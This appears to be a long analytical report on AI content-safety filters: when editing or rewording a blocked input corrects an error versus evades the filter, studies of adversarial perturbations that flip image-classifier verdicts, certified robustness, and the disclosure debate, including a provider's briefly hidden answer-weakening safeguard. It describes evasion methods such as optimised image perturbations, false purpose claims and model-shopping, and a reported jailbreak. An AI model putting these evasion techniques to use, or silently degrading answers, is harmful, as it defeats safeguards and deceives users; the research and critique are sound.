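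According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), recourse aims to change a future decision, while contestability aims to change a past one. Telling a user to "modify and try again" offers recourse, even if the user did nothing wrong. The new version may pass, but the old block stays on the record, which matters if the provider counts blocks before suspending an account.

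### When people adapt to a classifier

Strategic classification studies the same behaviour from the decision maker's side. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant may then alter an input at some cost before Jury classifies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes the input only if doing so costs less than 2. The paper's example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Parents who learn of this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

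Jury's payoff is the probability that the final verdict matches the true status of the *original* input. The payoff therefore rises when a wrongly blocked user alters an input and gets through, because the original was allowed. It falls when a user removes the prohibited part of a picture and gets through, because the original was prohibited. That second result is perverse for a content filter, since the new picture breaks no rule.

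*Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) studies cases where users and the system both want the correct answer, including recommendation systems, and finds that users' strategic changes can then help the system as well. This applies to a wrongly blocked user, because she and the provider both want the filter to allow her content. But other people submit content hoping the filter will wrongly allow it, and their submissions may look like hers.

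Defending a filter against evasion can also burden people with harmless requests. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines a classifier's social burden as the average cost that deserving people must bear to be classified correctly. It proves that any gain in accuracy over the best classifier that ignores strategic behaviour also increases this burden. In American lending, the paper notes, even creditworthy people open extra credit lines just to raise their scores. The proof assumes that the cost of a change depends only on how deserving it makes a person look. This assumption fits images less well, because one click may affect the classification as much as an hour of retouching. Still, if a provider makes its filter stricter because some people reword prohibited requests, people with harmless requests will plausibly have to reword theirs more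 often too.

### Three things that a change can act on

None of these works classifies the changes that a user of a safety filter might make, but Cofone and Strandburg's account of gaming suggests a way to do it. In their account, a change counts as gaming only if it raises a person's score without improving their true eligibility or reflecting it more accurately. Applied to filters, this condition separates changes that make an input more acceptable or help the filter judge it accurately from changes that only help it pass.

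A content change, such as removing a weapon from a picture, alters what a viewer sees or a reader learns. If it turns prohibited content into allowed content, the filter is right to let the new version through. Content changes also tend to hurt evaders more than anyone else. Hardt and colleagues, who tested their approach on spam from a Brazilian social network, point out that a spammer who deletes a link to malware defeats the purpose of the message.

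Adding information leaves the content unchanged and gives the filter a true fact relevant to its decision, such as that a nude is a museum piece. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a fact overruling evidence if it would reverse the decision. They prove that an ideal predictor makes no more errors on average with extra evidence than without it, assuming the evidence is true. They leave open who should supply and judge the evidence when the two sides have opposed interests.

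A surface change alters only what the filter reacts to. The content keeps the same meaning and status, and the change gives no new reason to allow it. Examples include replacing a word with a synonym that the filter does not recognise and adding a perturbation that no viewer would notice.

Correction and evasion are easier to tell apart in lending than in content filtering. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) describes recourse as something applicants do in the world, such as paying off a debt, and the loan form only records the result. A picture sent to a filter is both what the rules apply to and the evidence for applying them, so editing the file can change the facts or only disguise them.

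A provider has the most reason to welcome content changes, some reason to welcome added information, and the least to welcome surface changes. This ranking is only a presumption. The applicant who deletes signs of gender from her résumé has made a surface change, since she is no better qualified and the employer knows less about her. Yet Cofone and Strandburg are surely right that she has corrected an error, because the software was reacting to something that should never have counted.

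### Five hard cases

Whether cropping a picture is a content change, a surface change or evasion depends on what the crop removes. Suppose a dermatologist photographs a mole on a patient's chest and a filter blocks the picture as nudity. Cropping it to the mole is a content change, because the picture no longer shows what the rule is about. That crop may also remove something useful, if the provider allows medical nudity and a colleague needs to see the surrounding skin. Trimming a sliver of blank wall would be a surface change. Cropping out evidence against the picture, such as a caption showing that the patient never agreed to publication, is evasion, because the picture is still prohibited but the filter has less evidence of that.

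Providers have different rules on swimwear, so the same edit to a catalogue may be a correction on one service and evasion on another. If a service allows the pictures but its filter blocks them, the retailer could replace the models with mannequins, state that the pictures come from a shop's catalogue, or alter the background until the filter accepts them. All three would correct the filter's error. Mannequins would probably sell less swimwear, and the statement helps only if the filter can use it. Altering the background is the smallest sacrifice for the retailer, but it would also be the smallest sacrifice for someone trying to get a prohibited picture past the filter.

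Correction is even harder to tell from evasion when a user states a purpose. In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant gets the money by claiming two more pets than she has, because the bank never checks pets. A person who writes "I am a toxicologist" may be telling the truth, and for dangerous knowledge the truth may decide whether the request is allowed. The same words from someone who isn't a toxicologist are evasion, and a filter can't tell the two apart from the text alone. In Hardt and colleagues' game, everyone who would benefit from the claim will make it, because it takes no effort and carries no penalty, so the claim doesn't help a filter identify honest users. It becomes useful evidence only when someone checks it or when lying takes substantial effort or carries a serious penalty.

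Replacing an encoded string with plain text keeps the meaning the same but in effect gives the filter more information, because it can now read what it previously had to infer. This makes the filter more likely to allow harmless text and to catch prohibited text. Encoding plain text hides its meaning, so an edit can be a correction even when reversing it would be evasion. However, if a user keeps the encoded string and adds a translation, the translation may be false.

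Switching to a laxer model changes *f* and leaves the input *x* alone. If the provider offers the switch, as Anthropic does, it is hardly evasion. A weaker model may also justify looser rules because its answers can do less damage, so both the block and the later answer may be correct. In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, Kay and colleagues (2024) similarly left the user's input alone and let people set a toxicity filter's threshold, which improved usability in a pilot with 30 people.

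Trying several models under the same rules is different, because disagreement between them is evidence that a judgment may be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues show that if ten equally good models, drawn at random, split seven to three on a case, the chance that any given one has judged it incorrectly on the available facts is at least about 30%. But a user who picks the most permissive model is not drawing at random. The filter in the earlier hypothetical example rightly blocked 950 prohibited images and wrongly blocked 9,990 harmless ones. If everyone whose image was blocked tried a second filter with the same error rates but independent errors, about 9,890 of the harmless images would pass and only about 48 of the prohibited ones. If they could try nine other filters instead of one, about 350 prohibited images would pass, but hardly any more harmless ones would. Real filters probably share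 many of their errors, so a second opinion would help innocent users less than this. The pattern is still a reason to allow one switch rather than unlimited switches.

### Intent, status or effect

Some providers' terms forbid only *intentional* bypassing, which makes intent the test. This suits punishment, since it spares people who get past a filter by accident. The best objection is that the damage doesn't depend on intent. Someone who misreads the rules in good faith and rewords a prohibited request gets the same output as an attacker. The test also catches an honest user who rewords a harmless request, because she intends to get past the filter. To excuse her, one has to ask whether she intended to obtain prohibited content, and answering that requires knowing which content is prohibited.

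The status test in the table above gives the right result in her case, but it works badly as a rule for users to apply to themselves. Nearly everyone who objects to a block thinks or claims that their content is allowed, so a rule that lets people work around the filter whenever they are right leaves each of them to decide whether they are. The test also gives no answer where the rules are vague. The status of a request like the toxicologist's may depend on what the person plans to do, which means considering intent again.

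The remaining test is how the filter would be affected if everyone it blocked made the same change. Replacing code with plain text passes this test, but changing a picture's background may fail it. An obvious objection is that the test rules out a harmless change because of what other people might do with it. The result also depends on the filter's weaknesses, since changing a background does no harm if the filter ignores backgrounds.

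How much the effect matters depends on the stakes. If a surface change worked equally well for harmless and prohibited images, it would release 9,990 harmless images for every 950 prohibited ones in the hypothetical example. Hardt and colleagues' game counts all errors alike, and by that measure the filter would become more accurate, because most of its blocks were mistakes. The change would do more harm than good only if a miss did more than about ten and a half times the damage of an erroneous block. That might not be true for swimwear, but it is plainly true for help with biological weapons.

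Each of the three tests is best suited to a different decision. Status settles whether a particular user corrected an error or evaded the filter. Effect is the better guide to what a provider should recommend to everybody, because the provider cannot choose who follows its advice. Intent matters most when the provider is deciding whether to suspend someone. A retailer who changed a background to get permissible swimwear through has therefore not evaded the filter and deserves no penalty, even if the provider would be unwise to publish the trick.

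## How easily do small changes to an image alter a classifier's verdict?

The retailer who alters a background to get permissible swimwear photographs through a filter is relying on a weakness in the classifier, because the rules allow the photographs with either background. Optimised changes, found by a computer search that uses a known classifier to look for whatever will shift the verdict, often reverse it even when a person can barely see them. Ordinary changes, such as compression, cropping or camera sensor noise, arise in everyday use and aren't designed to affect a classifier. They seem to reverse verdicts much less often, although the evidence on them is thinner.

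### Optimised changes

In 2024 Meta tested its own safety classifier for conversations that include pictures (Chi, Karn and colleagues, *Llama Guard 3 Vision*). The researchers took 100 harmful conversations and optimised a small change to the picture in each to mislead the classifier. A digital image usually stores the red, green and blue of every pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, and the changes moved each number by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. When the classifier judged the user's request without the chatbot's answer, it misjudged 21% of the harmful requests as safe before the pictures were changed and 70% afterwards.

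Judging the answer worked much better than judging the request. The share of misses rose from 6% to 22%, and reached only 27% with no limit on the size of the perturbation, compared with 82% for requests. This is probably because a harmful answer stays in plain text however the image is changed. Chi and colleagues therefore recommend checking both the request and the answer.

These figures are close to a worst case. Anyone can download the classifier, so the search had full access to it. The search also had the chatbot's harmful answer, which the filter would normally hide from a real attacker. Chi and colleagues call the results a reasonable upper bound for practical situations, but that is a judgement about attackers, and a better search could exceed it. With only 100 conversations, the 70% figure also has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

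*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed that perturbations can also make safe images look unsafe to classifiers of this kind. Chi and colleagues saw no useful purpose in this reverse attack.

### The same amount of noise, random or optimised

*UnsafeBench* (2024) directly compares the effects of random and optimised noise of the same maximum size. The benchmark contains 10,146 images, some from the web and some AI-generated, labelled for 11 categories of unsafe content. For each of seven openly available classifiers, the researchers drew 500 images that the classifier had judged correctly, and repeated the draw three times. They then added either random noise or noise from one of three optimisation methods, changing each colour value by at most 1% of its range, about a third of the limit in Meta's test. They also trained their own classifier on the benchmark, starting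 from the general-purpose model LLaVA, and tested it the same way on other images.

| Classifier | Verdicts still correct after random noise | Verdicts still correct after optimised noise |
|---|---|---|
| Five conventional classifiers | 99.9% to 100% | 0% to 71% |
| InstructBLIP, a general-purpose model | 99.5% to 99.9% | 16% to 65% |
| LLaVA, a general-purpose model | 94.5% to 95.9% | 46% to 78% |
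| LLaVA after training on the benchmark | 96.6% to 98.6% | 88% to 96% |

The ranges cover different image sources and, in the last column, the three methods. Random noise raises a classifier's score in some parts of the image and lowers it in others, so most of its effect cancels out, whereas an optimised perturbation pushes the score in the same direction everywhere. Correct verdicts here include passing a harmless image, so some of the reversals let harmful images through and others blocked harmless ones.

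The last row is encouraging: training on the task made LLaVA far steadier, and its accuracy on the benchmark also rose. However, a classifier that withstands a fixed set of attacks may still fail against others. The perturbations were also smaller than Meta's, so the 88% to 96% figures cannot be compared with the results for Llama Guard 3 Vision.

### Newer classifiers

Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes a later version, Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and the same vision encoder (the part that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content) as Meta's Llama 4 models. Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision on the older Llama 3.2, so its 70% figure is a poor guide to Llama Guard 4. In *UnsafeBench*, classifiers that started from large pre-trained models withstood optimised noise better than one trained from scratch. This is some reason to expect recent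 classifiers to be more robust, though Llama Guard 3 Vision also started from a large pre-trained model.

Google uses "robust" in the subtitle of *ShieldGemma 2* to mean that the model copes with difficult pictures, and measured its accuracy on two sets of unperturbed images. To improve that accuracy, Google found image descriptions that the previous ShieldGemma judged differently from a much larger model, generated pictures from them, and added these borderline cases to the training data. On Google's own test, this raised the share of violence flags that were correct by about four percentage points and slightly reduced the misses. For sexual images, it produced fewer wrong flags but somewhat more misses. Someone with a harmless picture that resembles a prohibited one probably gains more from this sort of robustness than from resistance to perturbations.

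Recent classifiers also err on unaltered images. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini missed between 4.1% and 36% of the sexual content in a large synthetic collection.

### A sturdier detector, and who pays for it

Developers can train a classifier to resist perturbations, but a 2025 experiment on the LAION image dataset shows how this can disadvantage people with harmless images. LAION-5B is a public collection of links to captioned pictures. Its maintainers used a detector for sexual content to remove about 176 million images, roughly 3% of the total. The detector is a small classifier that was trained on 240,000 pictures and runs on the output of a publicly available vision encoder.

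Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, retrained a similar encoder on perturbed pictures until its output for each one stayed close to the original encoder's output for the clean version. Their detector compares a new picture with 1,000 labelled examples and gives it the label of the most similar one. They tested both detectors on pornographic and neutral images, with perturbations of up to 8 steps out of 255. They also tried a combination that rejects a picture if either detector does.

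| Detector | Harmless images passed | Unsafe images caught | Harmless images passed, perturbed | Unsafe images caught, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 13.1% | 28.2% |
| Robust detector | 92.2% | 98.4% | 56.4% | 82.8% |
| Both combined | 89.6% | 99.8% | 9.3% | 91.0% |

The search for perturbations in this test used only the public encoder, not the classifier on top of it. When the search used the whole LAION detector, the detector caught none of the perturbed unsafe images.

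The combination raises the share of perturbed unsafe images caught from 28.2% to at least 91.0%, but it also raises the rate of erroneous blocks from 1.8% to 10.4%. Croce and colleagues consider the loss of safe images acceptable, and for a dataset they are surely right, since nobody is waiting for any particular picture among billions. The loss would matter more in an image service, where users are waiting for their pictures. In the earlier hypothetical stream of 1,000,000 images, 1,000 of them prohibited, switching from LAION's detector to the combination would block about 86,000 more harmless images. If every prohibited image carried a perturbation, the filter would catch about 630 more of them, with about 140 additional erroneous blocks for each extra catch. If only one in ten did, there would be about 1,300 for each. Whether the switch makes sense therefore depends on how many people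 attack the filter with optimised perturbations, which a provider may not know.

Combining the two detectors also makes the reverse attack easier, because a perturbation only has to fool one of them to get a harmless picture rejected. As few as 9.3% of perturbed harmless pictures passed.

The robust detector passed 6 percentage points fewer harmless images than LAION's, but the robust encoder accounts for only 3.2 of those points. When Croce and colleagues used the ordinary encoder with the same 1,000 examples, it passed 95.4% of harmless images. The rest of the gap may reflect the small set of examples, which is less than 1% of what LAION's detector learned from, and Croce and colleagues expect that a larger set would help. Robust training improved ordinary performance on another task, judging which of two pictures looks more like a third. The robust encoder matched people's choices in 90.6%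 of cases and the ordinary one in 87.2%. On standard image classification, though, the robust encoders lost accuracy. The trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance is common, but it varies with the task and the training.

### What a certificate guarantees

When an attack fails in any of these tests, a cleverer one may still succeed. Researchers can instead use a certificate, which is a proof that no change up to a stated size can reverse a given verdict.

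The usual technique is randomised smoothing. Instead of judging a picture once, the system makes thousands of copies, adds strong random noise to each, and has the classifier judge them all. It blocks the picture if the share of copies judged unsafe exceeds a threshold *τ*. A small change to the picture can only alter that share so much, because the noise is far larger than the change and the two sets of noisy copies largely overlap. For images alone, the certified size of change is

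*r* = *σ* · (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*τ*))

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p* is a cautious estimate of the share of copies judged unsafe, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The size *r* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. It can consist of a tiny change everywhere or a large one in a small area.

Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, extend this proof to pictures with accompanying text, because a harmless picture and a harmless caption can make a hateful meme together, and someone could alter both at once. They show that separate certificates for the picture and the text do not certify the pair. Their method certifies only blocks, guaranteeing that an "unsafe" verdict will stay "unsafe".

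The system blocks a meme if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 looks unsafe (*τ* = 0.000046). This low threshold accounts for much of the certified size. With a noise strength of 1 and half the copies judged unsafe, the formula gives a certified size of about 3.9, but it would give zero if the threshold were one half.

The main test used 400 memes that the classifier LLaVA-Guard had judged unsafe only when picture and text were combined. Delattre and colleagues averaged results over about 100 of them, leaving out memes for which no method gave a useful guarantee. The average certified change to the picture was 3.76, assuming an attacker also adds one token of text. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with colour values from 0 to 1, this would allow a change of about 1% to every value, so it would not cover a perturbation that used Meta's full 3% limit across the image. When the attacker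 could add three tokens and change the picture by 0.5, the method certified 38% of the verdicts. With five or more added tokens, it certified almost none.

Delattre and colleagues also attacked 20 of the examples directly and failed to break any certificate, even when they changed the image by three times the certified amount. The true limits may therefore be wider than the proven ones.

The noise itself makes the classifier less accurate. Adding noise only to the image lowered accuracy from 100% to 95.3% at the lower strength and 91.9% at the higher one. Also adding noise to the part of the text where an attacker might insert words lowered accuracy by about one more point. Adding noise throughout the text left accuracy at about one third, because replacing words at random destroys the meaning.

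For people with harmless content, the rate of erroneous blocks matters more, but the main test does not measure it because the classifier had flagged every meme in it. A rule that blocks a picture when one noisy copy in 22,000 looks unsafe could block many harmless pictures. Delattre and colleagues did verify that image noise alone does not lead to "unsafe" verdicts, which is somewhat reassuring, but a rate on ordinary harmless images would be better.

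Computing time is a further obstacle. A certificate took about 500 seconds per image on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, because the classifier has to run many times. At that rate, certifying a million images would take one chip almost 16 years. The fastest variant took 44 seconds per image but gave weaker guarantees.

A certified verdict can also be wrong. If the classifier mistakes a museum nude for pornography, the same guarantee that prevents evasion by small changes to the picture also prevents such changes from correcting the mistake, so the person affected needs some other remedy.

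### Ordinary edits

Random noise, the change in *UnsafeBench*'s robustness test that most resembles an ordinary edit, hardly affected the conventional classifiers. But this doesn't show that ordinary edits never matter, because the noise was very faint and the test did not include compression or cropping. Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) found in *Old Tricks, New Models* that simple edits made without any knowledge of the classifier reversed some verdicts of three commercial moderation services. The results varied widely by service, edit and type of content.

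*On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) reports how well models perform a related task, judging whether a picture is private or public, on about 1,800 test images. Two general-purpose models, LLaVA and Phi-3-V, were robust to compression and changes in lighting. Under the harshest treatment, the share of ambiguous answers, which the researchers had to translate into a verdict, rose from 7.1% to 33.5%. A safety filter built on such a model would also need a rule for ambiguous answers, and if that rule were to block them, poor image quality could cause false positives even if the model never classifies the picture as unsafe. It is uncertain whether safety classifiers behave like these privacy models.

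Cropping is hard to test because it can change what the picture shows. When the dermatologist crops a photograph to the mole, a good classifier should change its verdict. Random noise at 1% doesn't change the correct label, so any reversal counts as an error, but after a crop somebody has to decide again whether the rules allow the picture. That decision depends on the policy. When Google relabelled part of *UnsafeBench* under its own rules for *ShieldGemma 2*, the number of violating images fell sharply.

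### Different verdicts on the same picture

Users sometimes report that the same unedited picture passes on one attempt and fails on the next. A developer describes one such case in an undated post on Google's forum, *Nconsistent PROHIBITED_CONTENT errors (False Positives) in Kids' Virtual Try-On Project*. The developer's service shows parents how clothes would look on their children. According to the developer, the same photograph with the same request for a standard T-shirt succeeded once and was blocked the next time.

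This is one user's account, and the classifier may not have given different verdicts on the same image. An image generator produces a slightly different picture on every attempt, so a filter that checks the finished picture judges a new image each time. The developer suspects this is the cause, though to the user the filter appears to give inconsistent verdicts on the same photograph.

ShieldGemma 2 is designed so that, given the same picture and policy, it should calculate practically the same score every time. A general-purpose model's verdict depends a good deal on how the operator phrases the question. *UnsafeBench* tested GPT-4V on the same images with three different wordings. The model's F1 score, which combines misses and wrong flags on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.61 with one wording and 0.68 and 0.71 with the others. The study used a majority vote of the three, which added to the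 expense of a classifier that already cost about $20 and took 50 minutes for a single pass over 1,000 images. A provider that rewords its instructions to such a model can thus change the verdict on an unchanged picture.

### How far the tests bear on help-page advice

The results for optimised changes provide little evidence about whether the advice on help pages works, because someone who follows Higgsfield's suggestion to use a clearer reference picture isn't running a search against the classifier and usually has no access to it. The results do show that a picture can go from blocked to allowed while looking the same to a person, so a provider cannot treat a pass on the second attempt as proof that the user removed something prohibited.

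Tests of ordinary edits are more relevant, but *UnsafeBench* tested only images that the classifier had judged correctly, which excludes wrongly blocked ones. The near-perfect stability under random noise may not extend to those images.

Small edits may unblock harmless pictures more often than prohibited ones. In *UnsafeBench*, the images whose verdicts flipped under optimised noise tended to be those on which the classifier was already less confident. Suppose a filter blocks anything that scores above 0.50, and an edit happens to lower the score by 0.03. A harmless picture at 0.52 will now pass, while a prohibited one at 0.95 will stay blocked. Small edits will therefore unblock more harmless pictures than prohibited ones if most wrongly blocked pictures score just above the threshold, which is plausible because a useful classifier gives harmless pictures lower scores on average. But the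 classifier is confident in some of its errors, and a small edit won't unblock a museum nude that scores 0.95.

To measure this, an experiment would have to apply each kind of change that help pages recommend to both wrongly and rightly blocked pictures. It would also have to resubmit some pictures unaltered, because a service that generates a new image each time may accept the second attempt anyway. Without that comparison, users and providers will credit the edit for a result that may have been due to chance.

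## Does explaining how to avoid an erroneous block help people with prohibited content?

Explaining how to avoid an erroneous block usually helps people with prohibited content too, but how much depends on what the explanation contains. Higgsfield's suggestion to use a clearer reference picture is almost no help to someone with a prohibited picture. A help page that named a background that gets swimwear photographs past the filter would help people with prohibited photographs as much as the retailer. Advice to remove whatever breaks the rules is safer.

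### What a provider gives away

Without advice, an evader has to experiment to find out what a filter reacts to, which takes patience and some understanding of classifiers. Advice can lower the skill required, which matters most where an unskilled person can do as much damage as a skilled one. Someone who wants a fake sexual image of a colleague needs only the image, whereas someone who wants a biological weapon also needs a laboratory and the competence to use it. Vague advice, such as rewording the prompt, hardly helps evaders or honest users, since anyone whose prompt fails will think of that anyway.

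Publishing a tip also makes it available to attackers. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, and one of its four criteria is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the highest score on that criterion, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores zero. By that measure, a provider that put a working technique on its help page would make the jailbreak more severe. A private reply to one customer spreads less, although the customer could still post it.

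The remaining worry is that advice reveals what the filter reacts to. Disclosing a filter's rules gives away much less than disclosing its weaknesses. Along with the scale, Anthropic published a long list of the cybersecurity work that Fable 5's filters should and should not block. Ransomware is prohibited, for example, while debugging and installing security patches are meant to pass. Anthropic also acknowledged blocking many low-risk requests as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A security engineer can use the list to decide which tasks to send to another model, while an attacker learns that ransomware is prohibited, which was easy to guess. Revealing that a filter reacts to a particular word regardless of context would expose a weakness.

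### What attackers learn without help

People who favour openness reply that determined attackers will find the weaknesses anyway. The case of Fable 5 supports this argument. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and by 12 June researchers at Amazon had found a way, without needing a help page, to make it identify software vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from looking for. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government responded to the researchers' report with export controls, and Anthropic had to suspend the model for more than two weeks.

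But many people who submit prohibited content are not determined. Some will try once or twice and give up, and withholding an explanation can stop them even if it would never stop a government or a professional criminal. Casual evaders can do serious damage with a fake sexual image, so the argument that attackers learn everything anyway is weaker for image filters than for weapons filters.

Honest users are the least likely to learn how a filter works by experimenting. White, for example, tried the silhouette repeatedly without learning why Firefly had rejected it. Someone who regularly wants prohibited images has much more reason to study the filter than someone who is wrongly blocked once a year. Leaving blocks unexplained probably widens the gap between what these two groups know, though how many people in each group give up is unknown.

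Another argument for openness comes from computer security, where designers try not to rely on secrecy. A good cipher stays secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a filter that works only while nobody understands it is weak. The standard is worth aiming for, but a classifier has no key that the provider can keep secret while publishing the rest, and small optimised changes to an image still defeat many image classifiers. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Until filters improve, keeping their weaknesses secret can be useful as one layer of defence among several.

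But providers have their own reasons to overrate the risk of evasion. Cofone and Strandburg argued in an earlier article, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), that disclosure leads to harmful gaming in fewer situations than companies and governments tend to claim, and that decision makers prefer more secrecy than is good for society. Providers that don't explain their blocks also avoid having to defend the mistaken ones.

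The strength of both sides' arguments changes as providers respond to what users do. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes automated decisions as a cycle in which people adapt to an algorithm and its owner then adapts the algorithm to them. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic had found that several weaker, publicly available models could identify the same vulnerabilities. So more harmless requests were flagged in order to close a gap that had given attackers very little. Published tricks could start the same cycle. If evaders adopt a trick, the provider will stop it from working, and the honest users who relied on it will be blocked again, perhaps along with others.

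### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic went beyond staying silent about a filter's weaknesses by hiding one safeguard's operation from the people it affected. It abandoned this approach a day later.

The announcement of Fable 5 described filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). Requests they flagged would go to the less capable Opus 4.8, and the user would be told. A fourth safeguard appeared only in the model's 319-page system card. It covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as designing chips to run them or systems to spread training over many machines. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, reproduces the original passage. Fable would still answer such requests, but less effectively, and Anthropic would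 not tell the user. Anthropic might weaken the answers by altering the prompt, steering the model's internal calculations or slightly retraining the model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic's terms already forbade customers to use its products to develop competing models. The company feared speeding up rivals who might lack adequate safeguards, and a technical restriction would also work on those who ignored the terms. When it reversed the policy, Anthropic gave separate reasons for having kept the restriction secret, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be robust, which takes time, and that hidden ones can be narrower, which let it release the model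 quickly with very few false positives.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If every block comes with a notice, an attacker can keep adjusting a request until the notice disappears. To guard against this, the provider has to block a wide band of requests around the prohibited ones, and most requests in that band may be harmless. If the filter gives no notice, the attacker can only judge whether the answer seems worse than it should be, which is slow and uncertain, so the provider can block a narrower band. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes this case for Anthropic before criticising the policy, and notes that British government researchers had published an automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers that depended on seeing which requests the classifiers flagged.

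In the essay's comments, one reader argued that China would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers and treat them as refusals. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's best work may have nothing to compare those answers with. Neither had evidence. The essay also raises the question of why Anthropic did not hide its filters for cyberattacks, where evasion could do more damage. If secrecy makes a filter narrower and harder to evade, the case for secrecy should be strongest there.

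Critics objected mainly to how secrecy affects people with legitimate requests. Someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer can't report the error, switch to another model or explain their purpose, because they don't know the answer was weakened. The essay credits user complaints with making Anthropic's earlier filters more precise, and warns that a hidden safeguard could stay inaccurate, or even expand, unnoticed by outsiders. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, in the same week, a journalist asked Fable "What is protein?" and saw a visible filter move the conversation to a weaker model. Within a day or so, the same question got a normal answer. If the safeguard had been hidden, the journalist might only have thought that Fable was not very good at biology.

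The doubt also spread far beyond the affected requests, because anyone whose work came near AI development now had a reason to suspect every poor answer. The essay's author asked many friends who work on AI safety whether their research would trigger the safeguard, and almost none could tell. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He found the visible filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them.

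Others objected to the restriction itself. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, as saying that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everybody else's. Making the safeguard visible does not address that complaint, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

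Late on 10 June, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, like those in the other categories. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

The published figures don't show how many more. The 0.03% estimate covered all affected requests, including those Anthropic meant to affect. The company removed it from the revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which says only that the visible filter should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The card also reports that 20.9% of Fable's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult programming tasks, triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. At launch, Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Both numbers include Fable's other filters, so neither shows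 the effect of making this one visible.

Suppose that the hidden safeguard weakened the answers to 300 harmless requests in a million, the most that Anthropic's estimate allows, and that the visible one diverts 3,000 to a weaker model. Counting only those requests, honest users are better off with the visible version if a diversion is less than a tenth as harmful as a secretly weakened answer. That seems likely when the weaker model can do the job. One reader of the essay was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and thought the work was so good that they would not have noticed the switch without the notice. It is less likely for someone who needs Fable's full ability, although that person can at least look for help elsewhere. The visible version also gives other users less reason to suspect that their answers have been weakened.

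By September, the visible filter seems to have become fairly precise. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes its target as a "narrow set" of tasks and places it among the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Anthropic reported that its biology filter improved too, with about 85% fewer fallbacks after an August update. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September successor, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, despite a deliberately wide margin. Anthropic gives no error rates for any of these filters, so outsiders cannot check how narrow they are. Still, if its account is right, a filter can be both visible and reasonably narrow, and secrecy in June mainly gained Anthropic a few months.

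### What research on secrecy has found

Researchers in strategic classification have asked when a decision maker gains from hiding a classifier. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), Ghalme and colleagues define the price of opacity as the classifier's error rate when people don't know how it works minus its error rate when they do. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) notes that they were the first to show that this price can be positive, in which case publishing the classifier would reduce its errors.

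As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a bank's applicants deserve a loan if their starting score is above 0, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 2 points if they know it will get them the loan. The bank partly allows for this by setting its threshold at 1.5. If it publishes the threshold, everyone who starts at −0.5 or higher can reach it. The bank then correctly accepts the deserving people who started between 0 and 1.5, and wrongly accepts those who started between −0.5 and 0. If the bank instead keeps the threshold secret and everyone guesses slightly too low, all of these people stop just short of 1.5 and the bank rejects them.

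If the scores follow a standard bell curve centred on 0, about 43% of applicants are deserving people whom secrecy has shut out, and about 19% are undeserving people whom it has kept out, so secrecy raises the error rate by 24 percentage points. Similarly, if a photographer retakes a picture to fit what she thinks the rules are and is slightly wrong, the filter still blocks it.

However, the price of opacity weights both kinds of error equally, and safety filters exist because some misses are far more harmful than an erroneous block. Even in this example, where secrecy looks disastrous, secrecy would be worthwhile if each loan to an undeserving applicant did more than about 2.3 times as much harm as each wrongful rejection.

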